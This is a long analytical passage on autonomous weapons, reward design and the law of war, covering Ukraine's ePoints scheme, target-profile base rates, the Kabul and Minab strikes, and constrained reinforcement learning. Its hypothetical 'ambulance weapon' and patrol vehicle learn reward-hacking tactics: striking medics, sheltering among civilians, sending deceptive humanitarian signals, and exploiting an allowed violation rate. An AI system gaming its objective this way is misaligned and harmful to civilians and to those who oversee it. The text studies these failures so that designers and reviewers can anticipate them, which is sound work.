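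### Ukraine's ePoints

Ukraine now openly runs a points scheme called the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints. Units submit videos of their strikes to the government and earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for the equipment they destroy. They spend the points on drones in an online marketplace, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. By April 2026, 95% of drone units had signed up, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

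The values change with the needs of the war. The Jerusalem Post reported that in 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. By November 2025 a unit earned 12 points for killing a soldier and 120 for capturing one alive, according to Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025). The score for killing infantry had doubled by then, and an enemy drone operator was worth 25 points, according to the news report *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*. The same report says the cabinet agrees on the values, so the people who set this measure are known. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) attributes measurable improvements to the higher score for personnel, and counted a record 35,300 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in March 2026.

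The scheme keeps growing. During 2026 the government extended it to snipers, army aviation and the mobile groups that shoot down drones. In December it began awarding five times as many points for downing a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary Shahed, according to Bondarenko's *В пять раз больше мотивации* ("Five times the motivation", 2026). Units also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuation. *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, announced a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems, so units can now earn extra for tactics that nobody at the ministry had thought of. An optimizer is useful because it can also find such tactics, but in this scheme people watch the video before they award the points.

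Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue for the scheme in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025). Video gives reviewers evidence of whether the target was military, and a permanent record may deter crimes because investigators can return to it. If the government gives points only for lawful strikes, as the lawyers presume, a unit that wants better equipment has a reason to follow the law. They also warn that a unit might leave out a questionable attack, since it was unclear whether units had to submit all their footage. Units might also strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points, though the lawyers expect the shortage of munitions to discourage waste. They argue from how the incentives should work and offer no data on whether violations became rarer.

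The video requirement is a large improvement on the body count, because a unit can't earn points just by reporting a number. ArmyInform's *Record 'ePoints'* (2026) quotes the official in charge as saying that every strike has video confirmation, and the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a team that analyses thousands of hits a day. How well this prevents unlawful strikes depends on what the team checks, because footage can prove that a drone hit a man without showing that he was still a lawful target. The BBC also reports that "hit" and "destroyed" earn different amounts. This gives crews a reason to strike a damaged tank again, which is lawful. But if killing a soldier earned more than badly wounding him, the points would reward a second strike on a man too badly wounded to fight, which the law forbids.

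The points for captures create the opposite incentive. A soldier who offers to surrender is worth ten times as much alive as dead, so the lawful choice also earns more points. But this can only help when a surrender is possible. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026) reports more than 100 surrenders over a whole winter, while the same forces reported striking more than 33,000 soldiers in December alone. It is not known how many of those surrenders the points encouraged.

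Critics also worry that the scheme turns killing into a game. Bird and Lukomski accept that points may trivialise lethal force, but argue that drone warfare already distances soldiers from violence, and that reviewing their own strikes may restore some accountability. The critics' worry applies to the people who write a machine's objective, but not directly to the machine, which has no moral seriousness to lose. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said that assigning a value to lives had become "pretty much emotionless".

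### How far the comparison holds for machines

The Colombian soldiers knew they were cheating, and they had to deceive someone to collect their reward. The ambulance weapon's score involves no deception, since the battery really is silent for as long as the score indicates. False reports leave traces that investigators can find: a reporter working with Buckley noticed that there were too few weapons for so many dead, and in Colombia forensic tests showed that a supposed fighter's gun had never been fired. An auditor who checked the ambulance weapon's score, however, would find it correct. But hiding its targets would not raise the weapon's score, so if its makers keep a record of what it attacked, the ambulances will be in it.

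In the Colombian model's terms, α is 1 for the ambulance weapon, meaning the extra hours count in full however good the courts are. Conscience and fear of prosecution, which can deter a soldier from murder, are also absent unless the makers build in some equivalent.

People sometimes resist a bad measure. The sergeant in the Mekong Delta wrote to his superiors. In Colombia, a general who took over a brigade investigated its suspiciously high number of kills and dismissed the colonel responsible for many of them. The brigade's reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year. But a weapon that has learned the ambulance plan will carry it out whenever the conditions are right, and so will every copy of the weapon.

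Some differences between the ambulance weapon and the Colombian army favour the weapon. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that courts got worse where colonels were in charge, and describe officers who worked to corrupt or block the judiciary. The weapon has no career to protect by interfering with courts. Its makers can also discover a bad objective in simulation, whereas the effects of Colombia's rewards became known only after thousands of people had died.

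Speedy Express and the false positives are notorious cases, so they cannot show how often measures go wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies in which stronger incentives for public servants in developing countries generally worked, mostly where there was some monitoring. The military cases are better evidence about particular measures than about measures in general. If soldiers raised a count by killing civilians, an optimizer given the same count may find that method too.

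### Questions to ask about an objective

The people who write a weapon's objective can ask, before training begins, who verifies the count it rewards, what that count omits and what the easiest way to raise it would be.

| Measure | Who verifies it | What it omits | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy dead in Speedy Express | The units that gained from it | Whether the dead were fighters | Shoot anyone who runs |
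| Guerrillas killed in Colombia | The army, with weak courts behind it | Whether there was a fight | Kill a civilian and plant a gun |
| ePoints | A team that reviews videos | Attacks that units may choose not to submit | Strike on thin intelligence, if reviewers accept it |
| Silent hours in the ambulance case | Sensors | What the weapon attacked | Hit the ambulances too |

Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Prendergast's rule against paying for performance when the same person both diagnoses and cures the problem. In Colombia, soldiers decided who was a guerrilla and then collected the reward for killing him. Sensors solve this problem for the ambulance weapon, because the weapon cannot report silent hours that didn't happen, but they don't show how it produced the silence. Someone independent would also have to examine that, and have the authority to reject the result.

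The people who write a measure can look for what it omits by imagining two operations with the same score and asking whether the commander would care which one took place. For example, two operations might each stop an enemy battery from firing for 7 hours, one by destroying launchers and the other by killing medics. If the commander would reject the second whatever its score, the objective leaves out something the commander cares about.

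People who know the work are the best ones to ask about the easiest way to meet the objective, since the makers may think only of the method they intended. An officer who has fought air-defence batteries might point out that a battery stays silent for as long as its replacement crews are afraid to come, which leads to the question of what would frighten them. Such an officer might foresee attacks on the people who come to help after a strike, because humans have already thought of that method without machines. The officer would probably not have foreseen a trick like riding a box across a simulated playground, which no soldier has ever done.

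## Describing the target: when a match to the criteria is still a civilian

To restrict the ambulance weapon to launchers, its makers would have needed a target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, calls profiles a technical necessity for any system that finds and strikes targets by itself. The commander might also want to stop the replacement crews, who are soldiers and lawful targets. If the makers described the crews' lorries as vehicles that drive towards the battery within an hour of a strike, ambulances would also fit the description.

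### Sensor readings and legal categories

Existing weapons rely on proxies such as weight, heat shape, sound and radar signature, according to the British non-profit Article 36 (2019). An anti-vehicle mine, for example, responds to weight, and a loaded bus may be heavy enough to set it off. The group's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* describes target profiles as a simplification of reality and adds that a machine does not recognise a person as a person.

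Whether a target is lawful depends on facts that no sensor reads directly.

| Legal question | What a sensor can register | Who or what could match wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Status: does this person belong to the armed forces? | A human heat shape, a rifle | A herder who carries a rifle against wolves |
| Conduct: is this civilian taking a direct part in the fighting now? | Someone digging beside a road at night | A farmer repairing a ditch |
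| Surrender: has this soldier given up? | Posture, movement | A soldier with raised hands and a rifle still on his back |
| Present use: does this building now contribute to military action? | Its outline and position | A school in a former barracks |

Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within minutes. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection once they clearly surrender.

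A strike can therefore meet every criterion and still violate distinction. If the profile is an adult with a rifle within a kilometre of the front, the herder matches it without any sensor error, but he is a civilian who has taken no part in the fighting.

The law allows for reasonable mistakes, but under Additional Protocol I, an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school is not in military use. A weapon only checks whether its readings pass a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt to accept in every later strike. That person decides without seeing any of the targets. The user doesn't see them in advance either, as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out (ICRC, 2026).

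### Forty army trucks among two thousand civilian ones

Even when a target profile does well in tests, most of its matches can be wrong if genuine targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 40 military trucks and 2,000 civilian ones. If the profile matches 95% of the military trucks and 2% of the civilian ones, it selects 38 military trucks and 40 civilian trucks. More than half of the 78 trucks that the weapon would attack are civilian.

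A tester could truthfully describe this profile as 98% accurate, because it classifies 1,998 of the 2,040 trucks correctly. Most of those are civilian trucks that don't match it. But the commander needs to know what share of the matches are correct, and that depends on the area as much as on the profile.

| Situation | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 military and 2,000 civilian trucks | 38 | 40 | 49% |
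| The same, but camouflage cuts the catch rate to 40% | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| The same as the first row, but with a wrong-match rate of 0.1% | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| The original profile among 400 military and 400 civilian trucks | 380 | 8 | 98% |

The original catch rate of 95% is generous. Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, takes these figures from Pentagon data published in 2024, so they may understate what current systems can do. But even if recognition improves, soldiers will still hide their trucks, while civilians will usually have no reason to. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than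 half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

Adding a second sensor helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If such a sensor had the same error rates and the weapon required a match on both, about 36 military trucks and fewer than one civilian truck would match. In practice the errors tend to overlap. A civilian truck of the same model as the army's looks like a military truck on an ordinary camera and probably on a heat camera too.

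The law sets no percentage above which a match is good enough. Still, a commander who has seen these figures and activates the original weapon can hardly call the wrong strikes unforeseen. She can expect it to hit about 40 civilian trucks if it attacks every match, even though she can't know which ones.

### Searching for easy matches

So far the weapon has not chosen where to look for trucks. An optimizer that earns a point per match and can choose where to fly will look for places with many matches, whether or not the matches are correct. Suppose that in an hour over the forest where the army hides, it passes 4 military trucks and no civilian ones, and gets about 4 matches. In an hour over the main road, it passes 1,000 civilian trucks and gets 20 matches, all of them wrong. The road yields about five times as many points, so the weapon learns to patrol there.

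The weapon can also learn to look for targets in conditions where more civilian vehicles match its criteria. If civilian trucks look more like army trucks at dusk and from a low angle, so that 10% of them match instead of 2%, an hour over the road yields 100 matches instead of 20. The 2% that testers measured no longer describes the weapon's behaviour, because they measured it under conditions that the weapon has learned to avoid. The NetHack agent did much the same thing when it made itself hallucinate until a monster looked like the Oracle.

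The makers can remove this incentive when they train the weapon in a simulator. The simulator records which trucks are military, so the makers can award points only for attacking those and subtract points for attacking others, or rule out attacks on the others altogether. After a real strike, a match is easy to count, but finding out who owned a burnt-out truck may take weeks. Makers who retrain the weapon on its results in the field will therefore be tempted to reward it for matches.

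In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical system that is meant to reduce the enemy's presence and is scored on how little gunfire its microphones detect. It begins to attack construction sites and firework displays because silencing them reduces the noise. Colijn and Podar also warn that a target profile can go out of date during a war, for example when an army changes its uniforms.

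### Signature strikes and the Kabul strike

People made the decisions in the best-documented cases of this kind, and they too relied on proxies.

From about 2008 the United States carried out what officials called signature strikes, mainly in Pakistan. The CIA attacked people because their behaviour resembled that of militants, without knowing their names. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials considered the criteria too lax, and that sceptics gave the example of men loading fertiliser onto a truck, who might be bomb makers or farmers.

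In April 2015 President Obama announced that a January strike on an al-Qaeda compound had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that no civilians were there. They were apparently right that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda, but surveillance of the outside had not revealed the hostages.

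Nobody knows how often the signatures were wrong. In 2016 the US director of national intelligence estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. Outside organisations' estimates ranged from about 200 to 900. The official figures did not separate signature strikes from attacks on named individuals. Attackers who don't know whom they have targeted will also have trouble identifying the dead.

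On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had intelligence that Islamic State attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city, and followed one for about eight hours. It stopped near a building they associated with the group, and men loaded it with containers that US forces thought held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water.

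Each observation was consistent with both an attack and an aid worker's routine. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though viewers could easily have missed the child. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished no one.

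The inspector general could ask what the people in the strike cell believed and whether they had acted honestly. If an autonomous weapon had attacked the car for matching a profile, he would have had to ask the people who approved the profile, perhaps months earlier, and the commander who relied on it.

### What the designation of the Minab school rested on

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its full investigation by late September, but the findings that have become public mostly concern the target designation.

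A preliminary US inquiry reportedly blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. The agency's data showed the school as part of a military base. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that an analyst had reportedly questioned this as early as 2019, yet the military continued to revalidate the school as a target. The analyst had recorded the concern in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Washington Post instead reported that the database listed the building as a factory, according to Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school*.

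In either version, the record did not show the building's current use. The site had once been part of a naval compound. According to the Post's review of satellite images, walls separated the school from the base by 2015, and a playground was visible by 2017. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that Reuters found the school in a local business listing.

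Critics at first blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that human analysts had built the target list and missed the change. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), attributed more of the failure to software, though the headline overstates the findings. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to cut vetting work from hours to minutes. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed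 the site.

Humans compiled the list, kept the school on it and ordered the attack. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

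Better recognition of the building's outline would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the school was the building in the database. An autonomous weapon that took its target profile from the same record would have found a match, and so would any further check against that record.

### Signatures that civilians rarely produce

Trucks and buildings are difficult because soldiers and civilians use the same ones. Profiles are more reliable when they describe features that few civilian objects share. Civilian equipment rarely emits signals like those of the radar that guides an air-defence missile, and hardly anything civilian dives towards a warship at the speed of an anti-ship missile. With so few lookalikes, the base-rate problem almost disappears, but errors still happen. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft after mistaking them for missiles.

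A correct match only identifies the object. An army can park a radar next to a block of flats, where it emits the same signal as it would on an empty hill. Before attacking it, someone has to judge whether the expected harm to the residents would be excessive, and the target profile doesn't help with that judgment. In another of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, a drone finds its target in a crowded marketplace and attacks without accounting for the people nearby.

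An optimizer could even use harm to bystanders to achieve its objective. Suppose the ambulance weapon's profile permits attacks only on launchers. The weapon could leave one launcher standing, wait until the ambulances stop beside it, and then fire. This would kill the medics and keep replacement crews away, even though the weapon had aimed only at launchers. Because a profile restricts only what the weapon aims at, preventing this plan would also require limits on place and time, or on the harm the weapon may do to others.

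### Questions for whoever approves a profile

Most of these questions need an answer for each operation, because the answers depend on where the weapon will fly and who lives there.

- Which legal category does each sensor reading stand in for, and which civilians or protected people would produce the same reading?
- How many of them are there for each genuine target in this area at this time of day, and what share of the matches would therefore be wrong?
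- How old are the images and records behind the profile, and would a doubt that an analyst entered in some other system reach the person approving it?
- If a soldier surrenders or a building changes its use after activation, what would stop the attack?
- Does the weapon gain anything from a wrong match, and can it choose the places and conditions in which it searches?
- Who is likely to be standing next to a correct match?

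## Listing the effective methods that the law forbids

A target profile limits what a weapon aims at, but an optimizer can also break the law through its timing, its position or how it appears to the enemy. Legal advisers can look for such plans by taking each method of fighting that treaties forbid and asking whether the weapon's objective would reward it.

### Why forbidden methods score well

Some rules of war forbid methods that armies would find useful, and an optimizer may select those methods too. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy because they are very dangerous and difficult to guard against (quoted in Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015, *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*). A score that counts successful attacks would favour them for the same reason. Another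 forbidden method is the use of human shields, which were a common way to deter attacks in Iraq in 2003, according to Bouchié de Belle (2008).

In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese explain why armies agreed to give up some deceptions that worked. Treachery brings an immediate advantage, but if everyone practises it, nobody can trust a protective sign and all sides end up worse off. Kwik and Wiese worry that an AI system might account only for the immediate advantage. The ambulance weapon's score covers 12 hours, so it leaves out whatever the enemy does to ambulances the following month.

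Posing as a medical convoy works only if the enemy spares medical convoys, and hiding among civilians works only if the enemy tries not to harm civilians. A simulation in which the enemy ignores the law would therefore reveal neither method, just as a simulation without medics would not reveal the ambulance plan.

The table lists the main prohibited methods with the relevant articles of Additional Protocol I.

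| Method | A measure it could raise | What a reviewer would look for in test records | Does the ban depend on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfidy (Article 37) | Own vehicles that get through | Attacks made after the enemy held fire because the system seemed protected | Yes |
| Misuse of the red cross emblem (Article 38) | Attacks avoided | Any use of the emblem or its electronic equivalents | No |
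| Civilians as shields (Article 51(7)) | Hours of survival | Positions closer to civilians than the task requires | Yes |
| Attacks on medical units and the wounded (Articles 10, 12 and 21) | Hours of enemy silence | Strikes on medics or the wounded, even if the score rose for another apparent reason | No |
| Attacks on those who surrender (Article 41) | Enemy soldiers put out of action | Strikes on people who had stopped fighting | No |
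| Starvation of civilians (Article 54) | How soon a besieged town gives up | Damage to food, crops or water supplies | Partly |
| Violence meant to spread terror (Article 51(2)) | How quickly an area empties | Strikes with little military result, after which civilians fled | Yes |

### Ruses and perfidy

Most deception in war is lawful. Article 37 permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A warship may fly a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire.

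Perfidy exploits the enemy's respect for the law. Henderson and colleagues divide it into three elements: an act, an invitation to the enemy to believe that the law protects them or obliges them to protect the other side, and an intent to betray that belief. Article 37 also requires that an adversary be killed, injured or captured as a result, so destroying an empty vehicle by the same trick is not perfidy. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, the United States holds that the customary ban does not cover capture, while the ICRC holds that it does.

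Whether a machine's disguise is lawful depends largely on what it imitates. In 2014 the US Navy tested GhostSwimmer, an underwater vehicle about five feet long that looks and swims like a fish. Henderson and colleagues consider this mimicry closer to camouflage than to perfidy. An enemy ignores a fish because it looks harmless, not because the law protects it. They suggest asking whether someone deliberately tried to create false confidence about the machine's legal status.

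In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The defenders' software classifies it as medical and holds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill some defenders.

It is unclear whether software can have the "confidence" that Article 37 mentions. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that the word presupposes a subjective mental state that AI lacks, so deceiving a machine would rarely or never be perfidy under the current understanding of the law. The 2026 article that she co-wrote defines reliance by its function, so software relies on a signal if the signal makes it withhold an otherwise lawful attack. White and colleagues argue that requiring a mental state would put law-abiding armies at a disadvantage,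 because the more reliably their weapons spared medical convoys, the easier they would be to exploit. States would then have a reason to make their weapons ignore protective signals. The functional reading also fits the harm better, because the defenders who die are human whether the enemy deceives a person or a machine.

The attacker's intent is a harder problem. Suppose the convoy's makers did not program it to send humanitarian codes but rewarded it for getting through, and it learned in training that these codes stopped the enemy from firing. The codes still deceive the defenders, but it is not clear that anyone intended to betray them. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, takes the usual view that a weapon cannot have a guilty mind, but notes that a small group of scholars disagrees. White and colleagues look for intent in the people who design,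 deploy or direct the system. On this view, if none of those people knew what the convoy had learned, nobody committed perfidy.

They leave open whether recklessness or foreseeability should be enough in such a case. They also point out that a state could plan a deception and then claim that the system learned it by accident. To test that claim, investigators would probably need to examine the system and its designers' choices.

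Some of these cases would still violate Article 38, which bans improper use of the red cross whether or not anyone is harmed. Kwik and Wiese describe a hypothetical program that defends a military computer network and is rewarded for minimising successful attacks. It could learn from past data that attackers tend to spare the ICRC's systems, and disguise its own network as one of them. This would not be perfidy, because the program injures nobody. But from an initial reading of the law, Kwik and Wiese conclude that it would breach Article 38 even if the operators had not foreseen it, and even if the disguise deceived only another machine.

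The wording of Article 38 supports them on the red cross but helps them less on the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, where it forbids only deliberate misuse. If a machine learned to show a white flag, lawyers would again have to ask who intended it to do so.

An optimizer might not need an emblem. White and colleagues note that a signal people hear as random noise could make the enemy's software report a medical convoy. If an optimizer found such a signal without anyone's knowledge, neither article would clearly apply.

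### Staying near civilians

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack or to shield military operations. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Human Shields* defines active shielding as moving civilians to a military target, and passive shielding as moving a military target close to civilians. Most of the cases that states have condemned involved active shielding. ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields* mentions Iraq's threat in 1990 to place prisoners and civilians at strategic sites, and the UN peacekeepers held at ammunition bunkers and a radar site in the former Yugoslavia.

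A machine is more likely to learn passive shielding, because it can move itself. A reward for survival could be enough to teach it this, and makers have good reasons to include one. Goecks and colleagues worried that an artificial commander would sacrifice its own units whenever this raised its final score, so they subtracted points for losses. They found the penalty hard to balance against the commander's other goals.

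Suppose the makers of an armed patrol vehicle use a similar penalty, and the simulated enemy holds fire when an attack would harm many civilians. The vehicle survives longer on crowded streets than on empty ones, so it learns to stay in crowds. Its reward includes no term for civilians, and makers who look only at the score will see that losses have fallen.

Under Rule 97, shielding requires someone to place military objectives and civilians together intentionally, with the specific intent of trying to prevent an attack. The vehicle's makers had no such intent. Its position may also have an innocent explanation, such as a patrol route that runs through a town. Testers can check by running the simulation again with an enemy who fires regardless of civilians. If the vehicle now avoids the crowds, it had probably stayed near them because they protected it. The test shows what the behaviour achieves,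 not that any person wanted it, although anyone who reads the result can no longer claim they didn't know.

Even without that intent, the vehicle's users may breach Article 58, which requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas. This duty is much weaker than the ban on shielding. An army that has to defend a town cannot always keep its vehicles out of it. The Statute of the International Criminal Court also makes shielding a war crime, but not a failure to take these precautions.

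### Forbidden harm without a forbidden purpose

The bans on terror and starvation raise a similar difficulty. Article 51(2) forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Suppose a weapon earns points for keeping a road empty and learns to frighten villagers away from it. The villagers would be just as frightened as if someone had planned it, but nobody would have had the purpose the article requires.

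Other rules would make most such attacks unlawful anyway, because villages and fields are not normally military objectives. But if the weapon struck only lawful targets and had learned to select the ones that frightened the most people away, the case would depend much more on purpose.

Article 54 forbids destroying food and water supplies for the specific purpose of denying them to civilians or the enemy as sustenance. It makes an exception for supplies that feed only soldiers or directly support military action. But an army may not attack supplies that directly support military action if it can expect the attack to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. A reviewer can apply this limit without knowing anyone's purpose, by checking what the attacks in the test records would have done to the town's food and water.

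The ban on attacking medical units has no such condition, so the strike in the ambulance case is unlawful whatever the makers intended. A weapon that learned to shelter beside ambulances would be harder to judge than one that learned to destroy them.

Heller thinks the worry about accountability gaps is overstated. Soldiers also cause terrible harm without committing a crime, for example when one destroys a Red Cross ambulance that he honestly believes is an enemy tank. In Heller's view, unaccountable errors count against autonomous weapons only if the weapons make them more often than soldiers do. This comparison works well for a classifier that mistakes an ambulance for a tank, but less well for the ambulance weapon, which made no such mistake. When soldiers knowingly attack an ambulance to keep replacement crews away, at least one person has the guilty purpose.

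Heller also argues, more helpfully here, that an operator can hardly plead ignorance if she keeps using a weapon that she knows has acted unpredictably, especially if the result was unlawful. Not everyone involved has to know about the problem. In one of Heller's examples, a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones. The officer who activated it didn't know this, but the programmer had seen it in testing and could be guilty of aiding the crime.

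This reasoning can extend from knowledge to purpose. The patrol vehicles' first week among the crowds may surprise their commander. If she then reads a report that they survive by staying near civilians and sends them out again unchanged, an investigator has grounds to infer that she is using the civilians as cover. She might answer that she had no other vehicles and disliked where these ones went. The inference would be stronger if she had rejected an available fix or defended the behaviour by citing the low losses. Whether it would be enough for a conviction depends on the mental element of the crime.

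Inferring purpose from continued use does not protect the people harmed before anyone notices the pattern. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that before activating a weapon, its users must ensure that every possible strike will comply with the law, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of use. The paper adds that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its functioning can change after activation so that its user cannot predict or explain what it does. This standard does not require anyone to find a hidden purpose behind an unlawful strike. But a check of possible strikes could miss a vehicle that parks beside a school or transmits a false signal, because neither act is a strike.

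### What a list leaves out

Advisers may not think to apply the list to a system that looks harmless. Kwik and Wiese say the biggest challenge in their work was realising that a defensive program might misuse the emblem. They knew of nobody who had objected to AI in purely defensive cybersecurity, although Article 38 had existed since 1977.

An optimizer can also find a method that matches no entry on the list. Suppose the ambulance weapon's makers prevent it from attacking medical vehicles, and it learns to destroy the road to the battery instead. Replacement crews use the road, so it is probably a lawful target. But ambulances use it too, and the battery stays silent longer partly because crews refuse to serve where nobody can evacuate the wounded. Lawyers might disagree about whether this is an ordinary attack on a supply route or a violation of the duty to respect medical units, since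 it keeps them from reaching their patients. The proportionality rule may not settle the question, because it weighs harm to civilians, and the gunners who die waiting for an ambulance are soldiers.

Under the treaties' Martens Clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even in cases that the drafters did not foresee and no specific rule covers. A reviewer cannot search the test records for breaches of those principles, so someone has to read the plans that the optimizer found, including those that match nothing on the list of forbidden methods.

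## Writing the law in as a limit and not as a cost

A list of forbidden methods has no effect on an optimizer until engineers build it into the training or the weapon. They can subtract points for each violation, limit how many violations the system may commit on average, or block forbidden actions before the weapon carries them out.

### A penalty sets a price

A penalty is the easiest of these to add. The table shows how the two plans in the ambulance case score with different penalties for attacking the ambulances.

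| Points per silent hour | Penalty | Launchers only | Launchers and ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 13 |

If each hour is worth one point, the unlawful plan scores higher under any penalty below 4, and a penalty of 5 puts the lawful plan first. But if planners later decide that this battery matters more and double the value of an hour, the threshold rises to 8. The weapon then attacks ambulances again, because the penalty is still 5.

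The makers could set the penalty at 13 points, more than the weapon could gain in a 12-hour operation at one point per hour. That would be enough if the weapon could predict exactly what each plan would hit, but the weapon compares averages over uncertain outcomes. A 10% chance of destroying an ambulance subtracts only 1.3 points on average, so the weapon would take that risk for two more silent hours. A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this, but then even a 1% chance of hitting an ambulance by accident subtracts 10 points, more than the 7 that the launchers are worth, so the weapon does nothing.

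Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They prove that in some problems no penalty produces the best permitted result. Suppose a commander's orders allow damage to one empty warehouse but not to two. Sparing both gives 2 silent hours, damaging one gives 3 and damaging both gives 7. The best permitted plan is to damage one, but no penalty per warehouse makes that plan score highest. If the penalty is below 4 points, damaging both scores higher, and if it is above 1 point, sparing both does.

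Penalties are more likely to work when the designer knows every trick and how many points it earns. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot to clean a small grid with four patches of dirt. A sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much as taking it to the bin. A robot that learned only from the sensor took nothing to the bin. Covering a patch and ending a run still holding dirt each gained the robot 1 point, and Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever it did either. The retrained robot covered nothing and took two of the four patches to the bin.

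Osei reports that the tricks disappeared, but the paper's figures show that the robot still ended the run with one undelivered patch. Half of the training examples were demonstrations of honest cleaning, so it is unclear how much the penalty achieved by itself. Osei describes the method as constrained, but the experiment used a fixed penalty on a single layout. Osei derives a guarantee for a hard cap on the number of tricks but did not test such a cap.

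### A limit on average violations

The standard way to write a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes a task as a series of situations in which the system chooses actions, and it keeps a separate account of costs. In the notation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the aim is to find the policy π that achieves

max E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.

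Here τ is one run of the task, R(τ) is its total reward, and C(τ) is its total cost. E is the average over all the runs the policy π could produce, and κ is the highest average cost allowed.

For the ambulance weapon, R would be the number of silent hours and C the number of attacks on ambulances. Doubling the value of an hour no longer matters, because the limit is on the number of attacks, not on points. But a limit of 0.01 attacks per mission still permits an average of five attacks in 500 missions.

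An optimizer can score higher by using this allowance in full. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that when the limit matters, the best policy generally follows fixed rules in every situation but one, where it chooses at random between two actions, with the odds set to use up the limit exactly. The ambulance weapon would carry out the unlawful plan in 1% of its missions, which raises the average silence from 7 hours to 7.04. Over 500 missions, it would attack ambulances five times and gain 20 hours of silence in total.

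*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) studies how to compute policies that make no random choices. Such a policy would be safe in the simplest version of the ambulance case, because attacking ambulances in every mission would far exceed the limit. But if ambulances arrive unusually early in one mission in 100, the weapon can attack them in only those missions and stay within the limit.

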